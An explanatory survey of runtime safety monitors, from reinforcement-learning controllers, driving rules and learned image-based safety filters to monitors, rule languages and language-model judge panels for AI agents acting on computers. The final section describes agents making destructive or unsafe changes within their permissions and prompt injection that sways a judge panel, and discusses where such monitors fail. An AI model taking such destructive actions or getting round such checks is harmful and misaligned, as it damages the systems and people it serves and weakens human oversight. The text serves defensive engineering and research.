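In *reinforcement learning*, a network tries commands and adjusts itself to earn more reward. A monitor can prevent accidents during training by replacing dangerous commands. When it does, the training program can record either the network's command, with or without a penalty, or the monitor's replacement.

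*Neural Simplex Architecture* compared two ways of training networks to control a simulated inverted pendulum. Some networks learned from the commands that the fallback substituted for theirs. For the others, a dangerous command earned a penalty and ended the training run safely. After a million training steps, the researchers tested each network from 1,000 random starting positions. The networks trained on substituted commands proposed a dangerous command in every run, after about 15 steps on average. The penalised networks completed all 500 steps of every run without proposing one. The result was the same for two learning algorithms. The experiment does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of ending the run.

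The design also retrains the network during operation. While the fallback is in control, a simulation calculates where the network's own commands would have led, and the network learns from the result. A simulated rover made 10,000 trips through a fixed field of obstacles and needed the fallback on 456 of them. In tests from 1,000 starting positions without the monitor, retraining increased the number of runs that reached the target from 865 to 970 and reduced the number in which the network proposed a dangerous command from 100 to 8. For a simulated insulin pump, whose network the researchers had deliberately undertrained, retraining reduced the number of dangerous runs from all 1,000 to none.

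A larger study, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), tested whether networks come to depend on the monitor. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 networks to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, with ten random seeds for each setup, and tested every network with and without the monitor. The table gives the results for docking in two dimensions with a region-based monitor that enforced speed limits, using the learning algorithm PPO.

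| Training | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off | Steps with an intervention per run, monitor on | Steps over a limit per run, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 60% | 47% | 269 | 132 |
| No monitor, penalty for breaking limits | 67% | 68% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Monitor, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
| Monitor, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Monitor, substituted commands recorded | 0% | 0% | 371 | 18 |

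The networks in the third row docked almost as often without the monitor, but they were over a limit for about two-thirds of the flight, a safety problem that a test of success alone could miss. Hamilton and colleagues define dependence as a sharp drop in reward and success when the monitor is off, so these networks don't count as dependent, although by any ordinary standard they relied on the monitor to obey the limits. A penalty for interventions almost eliminated the problem. The networks in the last row completed only a few steps without the monitor and broke a limit on nearly all of them.

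When the monitor simulated the fallback, the networks clearly depended on it. Networks trained without a penalty docked in 92% of runs with the monitor and 34% without it. A penalty narrowed the gap to 73% with the monitor and 46% without it. In three dimensions, penalised networks did about equally well, docking in 89% of runs with the monitor and 92% without it. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that networks sometimes become dependent on the monitor, and that the random seed can affect whether they do.

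Whether a monitor speeds up learning depends on the algorithm. PPO, which learns from the commands of its current network, often learned faster with a monitor and a penalty. SAC, which explores more widely, benefited less, and it hardly ever docked in the two-dimensional task above in any of the setups tested. The task's designers had tuned its rewards for PPO, so this is not a fair test of SAC. Hamilton and colleagues found that a good reward mattered more than the monitor. They also say that when they repeated earlier studies without unfair advantages, almost all the reported benefits of safe-learning methods disappeared.

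A more recent experiment did find a benefit. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains a controller to choose each command and how long to wait before the next one, and treats longer waits as better. Removing the monitor and its penalty shortened the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a pole balanced on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a quadrotor. Because the researchers removed both together, the result does not show which of them helped.

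### Removing the monitor

A controller trained with a safety filter can come to depend on it. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) used SAC to train three simulated robots to cross an area with four obstacles while a filter corrected unsafe commands. When they removed the filter, the robots collided in 98.3% of runs.

Their explanation has two parts, and the car illustrates both. Suppose the car is at the boundary and the network proposes gentle, moderate or full throttle. The monitor brakes each time, so all three proposals lead to the same result and reward, and the network gets no evidence that throttle is dangerous there. The monitor also keeps the car out of states beyond the boundary, so the network never learns what to do in them.

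Gadipudi and colleagues address each part separately. Their networks learn from the commands that the robots actually carried out, and also learn to imitate the filter's answers in artificial near-collisions that the robots never have to enter. Robots trained this way, which could see only their surroundings, had no collisions in 1,800 test runs without the filter. Learning from executed commands alone still led to collisions in 8% of runs in the setting where SAC had failed. A rival method, which kept the filter during training and added penalties to the reward, led to collisions in 44% of runs there, and only 11% of robots reached their goals. Penalties are therefore less reliable in crowded scenes than the docking results suggest.

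The researchers removed the filter because its joint calculation for 20 robots took 16.9 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond control period and needed every robot's state and command. Without the filter, the system loses the guarantee that comes from checking each command. There were no collisions in 1,800 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 600 at 95% confidence, even if all the runs were equally difficult. Groups of 16 robots controlled by networks trained with three collided in 7% of runs. The method has its own proof, but it requires the artificial training states to cover the states met in operation. For robots with inertia, the researchers rely on measurements instead.

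Other researchers keep the monitor and accept that the network depends on it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a network trained and deployed with the same filter can do as well in the long run as one trained with the safety limits in mind. It argues against the common view that hard safety limits during training reduce the performance a network can eventually reach. The proof assumes that the filter keeps the system in the safe set, and it concerns the result of unlimited training, not the speed of learning. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise keeps one filter throughout, so that the network learns tactics that avoid needless overrides. *FAITH* (2026) also trains through the filter and leaves safety out of the task reward.

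This is reasonable as long as the monitor works. If it fails, a network that depends on it provides no backup. In the two-channel bound used for Sizewell B, the probability pA that the network fails is then close to 1, so safety depends on pB alone. Testing the network in simulation with the monitor off, as Hamilton and colleagues did, is an easy way to find out how dependent it has become.

### Intervening early or late

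Intervening late leaves the normal controller free and avoids false alarms, which in the F-16 could lead pilots to switch the system off. It may also help training. Hamilton and colleagues compared monitors that switch at the last moment with filters that make small corrections earlier. The filters led to successful docking sooner, but networks trained with last-moment switching earned more reward from the same amount of experience and performed better in the end. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of situations those networks encountered.

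One reason to intervene early is that the model and the sensors are never exact. With all three allowances, the car has to brake 1.40 from the wall. A monitor that waits until 0.71 because passengers prefer later braking is not proved safe for that car. Early intervention can also be gentler.

Preventing accidents and avoiding false alarms conflict only if the allowances require the monitor to intervene earlier than users will tolerate. For Auto GCAS, this would happen if they required more than 1.5 seconds. Moving the threshold would then reduce one kind of error but increase the other. A better terrain map, a faster fallback or a monitor that reads the proposed command would reduce the allowances. It is better to intervene as late as the allowances permit and work on reducing them.

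A penalty during training can also teach a learned controller to keep its distance from the boundary. In the docking study, this reduced interventions from 242 steps per run to about one with the same monitor. No proof guarantees that the controller will keep this distance, so the monitor still needs all its allowances.

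## Safe sets that are hard to write down

Every proof so far has started from a constraint set that somebody could write as an inequality. "Do not touch the wall" becomes d ≥ 0, and the rest is computation. Much of what people want a machine to avoid does not translate so easily, for at least four reasons:

- People may disagree about the limit. How close may a car pass a cyclist?
- Other agents may be able to cause an accident from every state. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop its neighbours from swerving into it.
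- The harm may depend on the past. Sending a message may be harmless unless the sender has just read a secret file.
- There may be no state variable for the harm. The joint angles of a robot arm do not show whether the bag it is lifting will spill.

### Disputed limits

Suppose a lane is 3.5 m wide, a cyclist takes up the 0.8 m nearest the kerb, and the car is 1.8 m wide. If the car has to leave a gap of 0.9 m, it has exactly enough room to pass within its lane. If it has to leave 1.5 m, it must cross the centre line by 0.6 m, so it will wait behind the cyclist whenever there is oncoming traffic. A monitor can enforce either gap, and the invariant proof works for both. Choosing between them means weighing the cyclist's safety and comfort against other people's delay, which is a matter for law and custom.

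Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They concede that the norms behind "reasonable" are fluid and courts clarify them only gradually, after accidents. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) likewise describes the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

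If people disagree about a number in the definition of safety, such as the gap a car must keep from a cyclist, engineers can leave it as a variable in the proof and let a regulator set it. This doesn't work if people also disagree about the formula, for example about whether the gap should grow with the car's speed or whether a child on a bicycle needs more room than an adult.

### Other drivers

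A car surrounded by other cars on a motorway has no safe state if those cars may do anything. Its viability kernel is empty, so a monitor built on worst-case assumptions would never allow it onto the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that forbidding such situations would mean staying in the parking lot.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model developed at Mobileye, therefore aims only to guarantee that the car will never *cause* an accident, provided that other road users' behaviour stays within stated bounds. It formalises five common-sense rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give you, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

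#### The following distance

For the rule about hitting someone from behind, suppose a rear car is travelling at speed v_r and a front car at v_f. The front car suddenly brakes with a deceleration of at most B. The rear car has a response time ρ, during which it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes with a deceleration of at least b, where b < B.

1. During the response time, the rear car covers v_r·ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
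2. It then needs (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) to stop.
3. The front car covers v_f²/(2B) before it stops.

The rear car must have at least the difference between these distances in hand, so the minimum safe distance is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. It is enough to compare the stopping points. Once the two cars have the same speed, the front car slows more strongly, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end.

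If the front car is stationary, the last term is zero. With the scaled car's accelerations of 1 and a response time of T, the remaining terms add up to v²/2 + 2vT + T², which is the state-only switching rule for the wall.

For example, if both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 10.4 m while it responds and reaches 21.5 m/s. It then needs another 38.5 m to stop, while the front car needs 25 m. The safe distance is 10.4 + 38.5 − 25, or about 23.9 m.

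When the distance falls below *d*_min, the rear car must make a *proper response*. It may accelerate at up to *a* for the response time, and must then brake at *b* or more until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops too close, it must stay stopped until the distance is safe. The proof that the rear car never hits the front car is an induction over these episodes. Each episode begins at a distance that is sufficient according to the formula, and ends with the rear car stationary or at a safe distance.

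Assigning responsibility also removes the conflict between the wall ahead and the truck behind, where one monitor required braking and the other full throttle. In RSS, the truck driver has to keep the distance, so the truck does not constrain the car's acceleration. The car can calculate a maximum acceleration for each vehicle ahead and stay at or below the lowest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if the car also had to speed up for vehicles approaching from behind, these limits could contradict each other.

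#### Objections to the assumptions about drivers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car cannot know how hard the front car can brake. If the front car in the example brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8 and the rear car accelerates while it responds, they collide at nearly 6 m/s. A higher B covers more vehicles but increases the distance from 23.9 m to 28.9 m for B = 10, and to 48.9 m if the front car might stop instantly. With cars 4.5 m long, a lane moving at 20 m/s carries about 2,500 cars an hour at 23.9 m spacing and about 1,350 at 48.9 m.

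They reply that regulators should set these values, since they define what any driver may assume about others. The values can differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry, wet and icy roads. This settles who is responsible for the values, but it doesn't make a collision caused by a wrong value any less harmful.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider it infeasible to drop the assumptions and instead measure how often the car crashes. They estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, and argue that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the test would have to start again after every change to the planning software. This supports having a rule that stays valid when the software changes, but somebody still has to check the rule's parameters against real traffic. *Responsibility-Sensitive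 Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, cites a study that calibrated the parameters on recordings of everyday driving. It also cites an extension of the model that allows for uncertain perception.

Another objection, from *Algorithmic Ethics*, is that RSS describes motion with equations but does not state its rules in a formal logic, so nobody can derive their logical consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly answers this by formalising RSS in KeYmaera X and proving safety and optimality for driving along a lane, though not for sideways movement.

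### Rules about the past

A monitor that looks only at the present cannot enforce a rule that depends on earlier events. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and halting it before a forbidden one. Whether a run breaks such a rule must depend on that run alone. The rule must also be a safety property in Lamport's sense, which means that every violation happens at a definite moment and nothing later can repair it. These limits apply however much memory the monitor has.

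#### Where memory helps

One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. A monitor can't tell from the send step alone whether the rule allows it. The monitor needs only one extra bit, set to 1 when the program first reads a file. If the bit counts as part of the state, the rule becomes an ordinary limit that forbids sending while the bit is 1.

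The same method works for physical systems. Suppose a shipment of vaccine spoils after a total of 60 minutes above 8 °C. A current reading of 5 °C does not show whether the vaccine has already spoiled, so engineers can add the total time above 8 °C as a state variable and compute the safe set like any other. If the backup cooler needs up to five minutes to bring the vaccine below 8 °C and can then keep it there, the monitor must start the cooler before a warm shipment's total passes 55 minutes.

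To enforce some safety properties, a monitor needs memory that grows without limit. An example is the rule that a number must always equal the sum of all its earlier values. Schneider saw no evidence that real security policies require this.

The extra variable is reliable only if the monitor detects every event that should update it. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find, and that the monitor's definition of "send" must include all of them.

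#### Where memory does not help

Even with a perfect memory of the run, a monitor cannot check a rule about *information flow*, which restricts what an observer can infer about a secret. Suppose the secret can be 0 or 1, and in this run it is 1 and the program prints 1. If the program would have printed 1 for either secret, the output reveals nothing. If it prints 1 only when the secret is 1, the output reveals the secret. The monitor sees the same run in both cases, because they differ only in what the program would have done with the other secret.

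Engineers can enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak. The ban on sending after reading does this for secrets stored in files, but it also blocks messages that would have revealed nothing.

A monitor also cannot enforce some availability rules by halting the program. "Nobody is denied the printer forever" is a liveness property, so halting cannot enforce it. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds" is a safety property, but the monitor cannot enforce it either, because halting the program does not stop the clock. The monitor can enforce a limit of 60 program steps, because a halted program takes no more steps, but the user still doesn't get to print.

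A similar gap appears in Schneider's rule for a shop that has taken a customer's money. The monitor can block the shop from doing anything else until it delivers, but it cannot make the shop deliver. A more powerful monitor than Schneider's could hold back the payment until the goods arrive.

Halting a program breaks none of the rules that Schneider's monitors can enforce, so several of these monitors can run at the same time. Monitors for a physical plant cannot rely on this, because a car keeps rolling when its controller halts.

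### Harm that only shows in an image

Spilling is a simple enough event, and a person can recognise it in a photograph. To write it as a limit on the state, however, engineers would need the position of everything in the bag and a model of how soft plastic folds. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, build a substitute for the state from camera images:

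1. They train a *world model* on recordings of the robot. One part, the encoder, compresses the camera images into a list of numbers called the *latent state*, z. Another part predicts the next latent state after a given action.
2. People or a program label the recorded images as safe or failed. A classifier learns from the labels to compute a margin ℓ(z), which is negative for failures.
3. Reinforcement learning inside the world model approximates a value V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}, where z′ is the predicted next latent state and the maximum is over the robot's actions. V is the smallest margin the robot would ever reach if it acted as safely as possible.
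4. During operation, the filter predicts where the proposed action leads. If V there is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it takes the safest action found during training.

This method applies Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to a learned state and learned dynamics instead of the real ones. The computation cannot be done on a grid because the latent state has hundreds of dimensions or more.

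Nakamura and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated car avoiding a circular obstacle, where they could calculate the true safe set for comparison. The learned monitor wrongly classed 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. Starting from 250 states in which a collision was avoidable, the learned fallback avoided it 240 times, compared with 246 for a fallback trained on the true state. When the training recordings contained no right turns, the monitor classed states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

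The next tasks had no convenient formula for safety. In a simulation, a robot had to lift a block from between two others. It could touch and tilt them but not knock either over. A real robot arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles, with a filter trained on 1,300 hand-labelled recordings.

| Task | Failures without the filter | Failures with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting the block, 50 runs | 36% | 20% |
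| Lifting the bag, poorly trained controller, 15 runs | 11 runs | 4 runs |
| Lifting the bag, well-trained controller, 15 runs | 1 run | 1 run |

On the block task, a rival filter that estimated the risk of failure reduced failures to 28%. A stricter threshold reduced them to 22% but left 70% of the attempts unfinished, whereas the filter of Nakamura and colleagues left none unfinished. Three of the four spills that remained with the poorly trained controller involved only one Skittle. These are clear improvements, but failure rates of 20% and 4 in 15 fall far short of a "guarantee" as earlier sections use the word, and 15 runs is a small sample.

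The same filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the M&M's bags well enough, but that the prediction of their movement was wrong because they were stiffer.

#### Predictions outside the training data

A world model can make badly wrong predictions where it has no training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which the training data never included a car entering a certain danger zone. When the model had to predict such an entry, the imagined car jumped to a safe place, so the filter detected no danger.

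One method treats uncertainty as a second kind of failure. It trains several predictors of the next latent state and measures how much they disagree. If the disagreement u exceeds a threshold ε, the method treats the predicted state as a failure even if the classifier labels it safe. The reachability calculation then steers the robot away from both kinds of failure.

*Conformal prediction* sets the threshold ε using held-out data, so that a stated share of similar new data will fall below it. The held-out data here are all familiar, so the method bounds how often the filter rejects familiar situations but not how often it accepts unfamiliar ones.

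#### Information missing from the images

More data does not help if the camera cannot detect the quantity that determines safety. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, gave a robot the task of holding a pan of wax over a hotplate and lifting it before the wax exceeded 72 °C. With only an ordinary colour camera, the safety filter failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials. With an added infrared camera, it prevented overheating in every trial.

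Ordinary accuracy figures made the problem look smaller than it was. A simple classifier using the colour camera's encoding was right 87% of the time, mainly because most images were safe. When safe and unsafe images counted equally, its accuracy was only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a second task, the camera showed the failure only when it was too late. The robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. Using the colour camera alone, the world model estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, it made this mistake only once. Kim and colleagues also trained models with the extra sensors and ran them with the colour camera alone. This made the robot safer but more cautious.

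An encoder can also lose information that is in the image. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, point out that if a safe state and an unsafe one have the same latent state, a filter that reads only the latent state must treat them alike. They simulated a ball in a maze and built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of a block, so that the same push was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. A filter that used the planner's encoder could not tell the scenes apart in any pair. A filter with a separate encoder, trained only on the safety labels, made the right decision in both scenes of 86% of the pairs. It also refused 16% of safe actions, compared with 30% for the first filter.

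Other work has made these filters more flexible. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses the learned value in a barrier condition, so the filter can correct an action smoothly instead of switching. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify a failure during operation by giving an image of it, and treats latent states that are similar enough to the image as failures.

### The guarantee that survives

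With a learned safe set, all three parts of the invariant proof (the starting state, the steps and the limit) become claims about the learned model. Suppose V solves its equation exactly and the world model predicts a single next state for each action. If V is non-negative at the start, the safest actions then keep the *predicted* latent state indefinitely outside the region that the classifier marks as failed.

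This holds however poor the labels or the model may be. To turn it into a claim about a real bag, somebody must also show that:

- the classifier is right about every state that can occur
- the predictions match the real motion
- the encoder keeps everything that affects spilling

Mootz and colleagues describe earlier results in which a certificate for the latent state still holds for the real system, despite small errors, if it includes two margins. One covers prediction errors, and the other covers differences in safety between real states that share the same latent state. Calculating either margin requires the true state, which is not available for the bag.

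Even the claim about the model is only approximate. Reinforcement learning does not solve the equation exactly, and Nakamura and colleagues add a discount γ, which gives later failures less weight, to make it converge. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure, when it drops to −1 and stays there. A state k steps before the failure then has the value 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, this value is positive seven or more steps before the failure, so those states would count as safe even though failure is unavoidable. With γ = 0.99, the same happens 69 or more steps before. Nakamura and colleagues say that their implementation has no formal assurance.

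A statistical guarantee is easier to obtain. Mootz and colleagues set their filter's threshold using unsafe actions held out from training, so that the filter accepts a new unsafe action with a probability of at most 2%. This bound holds only if the new action comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, which were random. It doesn't cover actions chosen by a planner, because those aren't random. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the bound to such actions for future work.

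The bound is also an average over all dangers. The filter with the planner's encoder accepted 1.8% of unsafe actions overall but 15% of those that were unsafe because of the block. Even a low error rate adds up over a run. About 17% of the recorded actions were unsafe. If a planner proposed unsafe actions at that rate and the filter's errors were independent, a filter that accepts 2% of unsafe actions would let at least one through in about 18% of 60-action runs.

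### Hazard analysis by engineers

In the older way of specifying a safe set, engineers list the hazards and write a limit for each one. SMOF, a framework from the French research laboratory LAAS-CNRS, automates the later steps. In the process described in *Case Study Report*, engineers start with a risk analysis. From each hazard they derive a safety invariant, using variables that the monitor can observe. They also list the interventions available to the monitor, such as applying a brake. A model checker, a program that searches all the states of a finite model, then looks for rules for when to use each intervention.

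Suppose a mobile robot could injure someone by driving fast with its arm extended. The invariant is that the arm is folded or the speed is below 0.5 m/s, and the monitor can brake or lock the arm. To act in time, the monitor needs a *safety margin*, here from 0.4 to 0.5 m/s. The search might produce two rules, one that locks the arm if it is folded at 0.4 m/s or more, and one that brakes if the arm is extended at 0.4 m/s or more.

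Braking at 0.4 m/s in every case would also be safe, but the robot could then never drive fast, even with its arm folded. SMOF therefore also checks that the rules are *permissive*, meaning they leave the robot able to do its work. Without the arm lock, no rules would be both safe and permissive, because the arm might start to extend while the robot is driving at full speed. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* reports that when the search finds no solution, the permissiveness requirement is often the reason. Later additions to the framework diagnose such cases and suggest new interventions. SMOF has been tested on industrial partners' robots for manufacturing, airport maintenance and feeding livestock.

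Engineers can read and dispute a rule produced this way, and the model checker's result covers every state of the finite model. But the rules protect only against hazards that somebody thought of and that the sensors can measure. A learned filter can respond to anything that people can recognise in an image, but it needs examples of the failure, and nobody can read its safe set. If two labellers disagree about how close a car may pass a cyclist, the classifier will learn some mixture of their opinions, and the disagreement won't appear in any specification.

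For the bag, engineers could write "hold it by the open end and lift it no faster than 5 cm/s". A monitor can measure both conditions and provably enforce them, but only tests would support the claim that they prevent spills. The rule would forbid many harmless movements that the learned filter allowed, such as sliding the bag slowly sideways by its closed end. The learned filter is probably the better choice for sweets, but a corrosive substance would justify the stricter rule.

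## State monitors for AI agents that act on computers

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a language model receives a task in words, chooses an action such as editing a file, making a payment or changing a cloud setting, reads the result and chooses the next action. The model is the learned controller. The plant is the computers and accounts it can act on, and the state is what they contain, such as files, balances, access rights and backups. Some state monitors are easier to build for software than for robots, because a bank balance is already a number, while a spill is hard to express as a limit on joint angles.

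Much of this state consists of exact records, so engineers can write conditions on it without allowing for measurement error.

| What the condition protects | Condition on the state | A change that it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Money | No balance is below zero, and the day's payments total at most £1,000 | An eleventh payment of £100 |
| Access | Nobody has a right that they lacked before the change | Making the agent an administrator |
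| Backups | At least one complete backup remains | Deleting the last restore point |
| Network | Every outgoing connection goes to an address on a list | Uploading a file to an unknown server |

To enforce the payment limit, the monitor has to keep a running total, as with the vaccine shipment.

The fallback can also be simpler than braking a car, because the monitor can refuse the action, undo it or halt the agent. If only the agent can change the state, refusing an action leaves the state unchanged, so every condition that held before still holds. The inductive proof of the switching rule then needs no equations of motion, because each step either leads to a state the monitor has checked or leaves the state unchanged.

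Refusing a single step in the middle of a task can do damage. If a monitor allows the withdrawal in a £100 transfer between two accounts but refuses the deposit, £100 disappears from the books. Databases prevent this with *transactions*, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. The monitor can judge the whole transfer and, if it refuses, *roll back*, or undo, both changes. Halting the agent is the most drastic fallback, and it can also do harm, such as leaving staff unpaid when a payroll agent stops on the last day of the month.

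### Three conditions on a database

Suppose an agent maintains a shop's customer database, which has 10,000 rows. The monitor accepts a change only if:

1. a complete backup less than 24 hours old exists, and still exists after the change
2. the number of rows stays within 1% of the number at the last backup, so between 9,900 and 10,100
3. the set of access rights after the change is contained in the set before it.

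The monitor runs the agent's command inside a transaction, counts the rows, compares the rights, checks the backup, and then either makes the change permanent or rolls it back. For effects inside the database, it can therefore inspect the next state before accepting it, whereas a region-based filter for a car has to predict that state. Some databases make certain commands permanent at once, such as deleting a whole table, so the monitor has to test those before they run.

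The second condition needs to compare each row count with a fixed reference. If it used the count just before each change, the agent could delete 1% of the remaining rows at a time and remove half the table in 69 deletions. If the reference is updated at each nightly backup, the same loss takes 69 days, so the shop also needs to keep some older backups.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes two disastrous changes that an agent has permission to make. In one, an agent trying to free disk space misunderstands a folder named "active" and deletes the database's only active restore points. In the other, an agent tries to fix a connection timeout by opening a database to the whole internet. He and Yu argue from these cases that static rules are not enough, but the cases are mainly evidence against rules about the form of a command. The first condition above blocks the deletion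 however the agent words the command, and the third blocks exposing the database if "access rights" includes the network addresses that may connect.

A harmful change can satisfy all three conditions. Suppose the agent is correcting one customer's bank details and leaves out the part of the command that selects the customer. All 10,000 rows now contain the same account number. The backup exists, the row count is unchanged and nobody has gained an access right, so the monitor accepts the change. If the shop refunds £20 each to 500 customers that night, £10,000 goes to one account. Restoring the backup repairs the table but does not recover the money.

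A fourth condition, that a task may alter at most ten rows, would have blocked this change. But it would not stop the agent from entering a wrong account number for the shop's largest customer. Nothing in the database shows which number is right, because that depends on the customer's bank. Engineers can add conditions for mistakes they foresee, but the monitor can't check whether the details are correct from the data it can read.

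### Where the comparison with a car breaks down

A car's state changes gradually. Its speed changes by less than 1 m/s in a tenth of a second whatever the network commands, so a monitor doesn't need to intervene until the car nears the boundary of the safe set. A computer's state has no such limit on how fast it can change, and a single command can delete an intact database.

A state-only rule has to guard against the worst possible command, so it is therefore almost useless here. If the agent's account has permission to delete the database, the rule would never let the agent act. Either the monitor has to examine each proposed action, or engineers have to remove permissions. Removing permissions is the stronger protection when the agent can work without them. For example, if the account cannot delete backups, the monitor doesn't need to check attempts to delete them.

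No equation predicts what an arbitrary script will do, either. Engineers can run it on a copy of the system first, but the copy needs dummy payment and mail services, so the trial doesn't show how the real ones would respond.

The monitor also cannot read all of the state. A company can inspect its own database but not a customer's inbox or a supplier's server. Its own records can also be misleading, as when the log lists a backup that only a test restore would show to be unreadable. Other people may also change the state between the monitor's check and the agent's action. To detect this, He and Yu attach each approval to a counter that goes up when the infrastructure changes, so that an approval given for an earlier state can be recognised as out of date.

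A rule about network destinations relies on the network enforcing it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models in misconfigured evaluations had reached real organisations, so the isolation assumed for those tests did not hold.

Some actions have no fallback. Nobody can unsend an email that a customer has read or make a published password secret again. Once the agent has taken such an action, the plant is outside the safe set and no command can bring it back, so the monitor has to check the action beforehand. A delay can make some of these actions reversible for a while. If outgoing messages wait in a queue for ten minutes, a person or a program can still delete them, but this helps only if the mistake is discovered in that time.

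Limiting the amount an agent can pay is often more useful than trying to recognise bad actions. With a limit of £1,000 a day, an error that goes unnoticed for three days costs at most £3,000, whichever payments were wrong. The harm from a leaked secret can't be capped in this way, because a single message may do all of it.

### AgentSpec's rules for actions

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, a money transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, asks the user. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a prepared action or tell the language model to examine its own plan. The last option is a weak fallback because it returns the decision to the component the rule was meant to guard.

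The rules for coding agents mostly test the program the agent is about to run, not the state of the computer. For instance, a developer can detect file deletion by searching the code for a delete command. A program that deletes the file through another function would pass that test, but a check on the files themselves would detect that one was missing.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 750 risky instructions for a coding agent, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories, with 58 attempts between them, the code did not contain the risk. Excluding those attempts, the rules flagged 333 of 364, or 91%. Of the 31 they missed, 22 were in the side-channel vulnerabilities category.

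A person inspected the flagged programs and found that 58 of the 333, about one in six, were harmless false alarms. These included all 24 programs flagged for "unsafe deserialization", which means rebuilding stored data in a way that can run hidden code.

In a second test, an agent directed a robot through household tasks. Without rules, it carried out as many as 79% of the dangerous instructions in one of the ten hazard categories. The rules reduced this to zero in every category, but also lowered the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.6% to 54.3%.

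Evaluating the checks took negligible time, averaging 2.8 milliseconds for the coding agent, whose runs lasted 25.4 seconds, although asking a user adds however long the user takes to answer. The results are encouraging for hazards that somebody has already listed, but the tests provide little evidence about others because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks.

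### Checks by other language models

He and Yu instead have other language models judge the proposed change. The agent submits the change with a record of its observations and its reasons for acting. Several models then vote on it. These models have read-only access, come from different model families, and take roles such as security auditor or database administrator. Riskier changes need stronger approval, some roles have a veto, and a separate gate carries out only approved changes.

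On 500 invented scenarios for cloud systems, a single model approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3%. He and Yu were testing their own system, and they left ambiguous scenarios out of the safety results, although judgement matters most in those cases. The median delay ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk, which would add about two and a half to seven minutes over 100 consecutive changes.

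The models can fail together, like the protection channels at Sizewell B. Suppose three models each wrongly approve 18.5% of unsafe changes, and a change needs approval from all three. Only 0.6% of unsafe changes would get through if the models' errors were independent, but 18.5% would if the errors were identical. He and Yu stress that shared training data and similar prompts make failures correlated, so they require different model families. They also warn that an attacker can win the panel's votes by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Instructions hidden in a log can't affect a check that only counts rows.

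A panel can consider questions that a count can't settle, such as whether opening a port is a reasonable response to a routing fault. It makes sense to check the exact conditions first and have the panel judge only the changes that meet them. The panel's approval then adds evidence, but it can't override a failed condition such as a missing backup.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending the structure behind a verified monitor to much more capable AI systems. Their design has three components:

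- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the car, these would be the equations of motion, the limit d ≥ 0 and the invariant proof. This does not require knowing how the AI system works internally.

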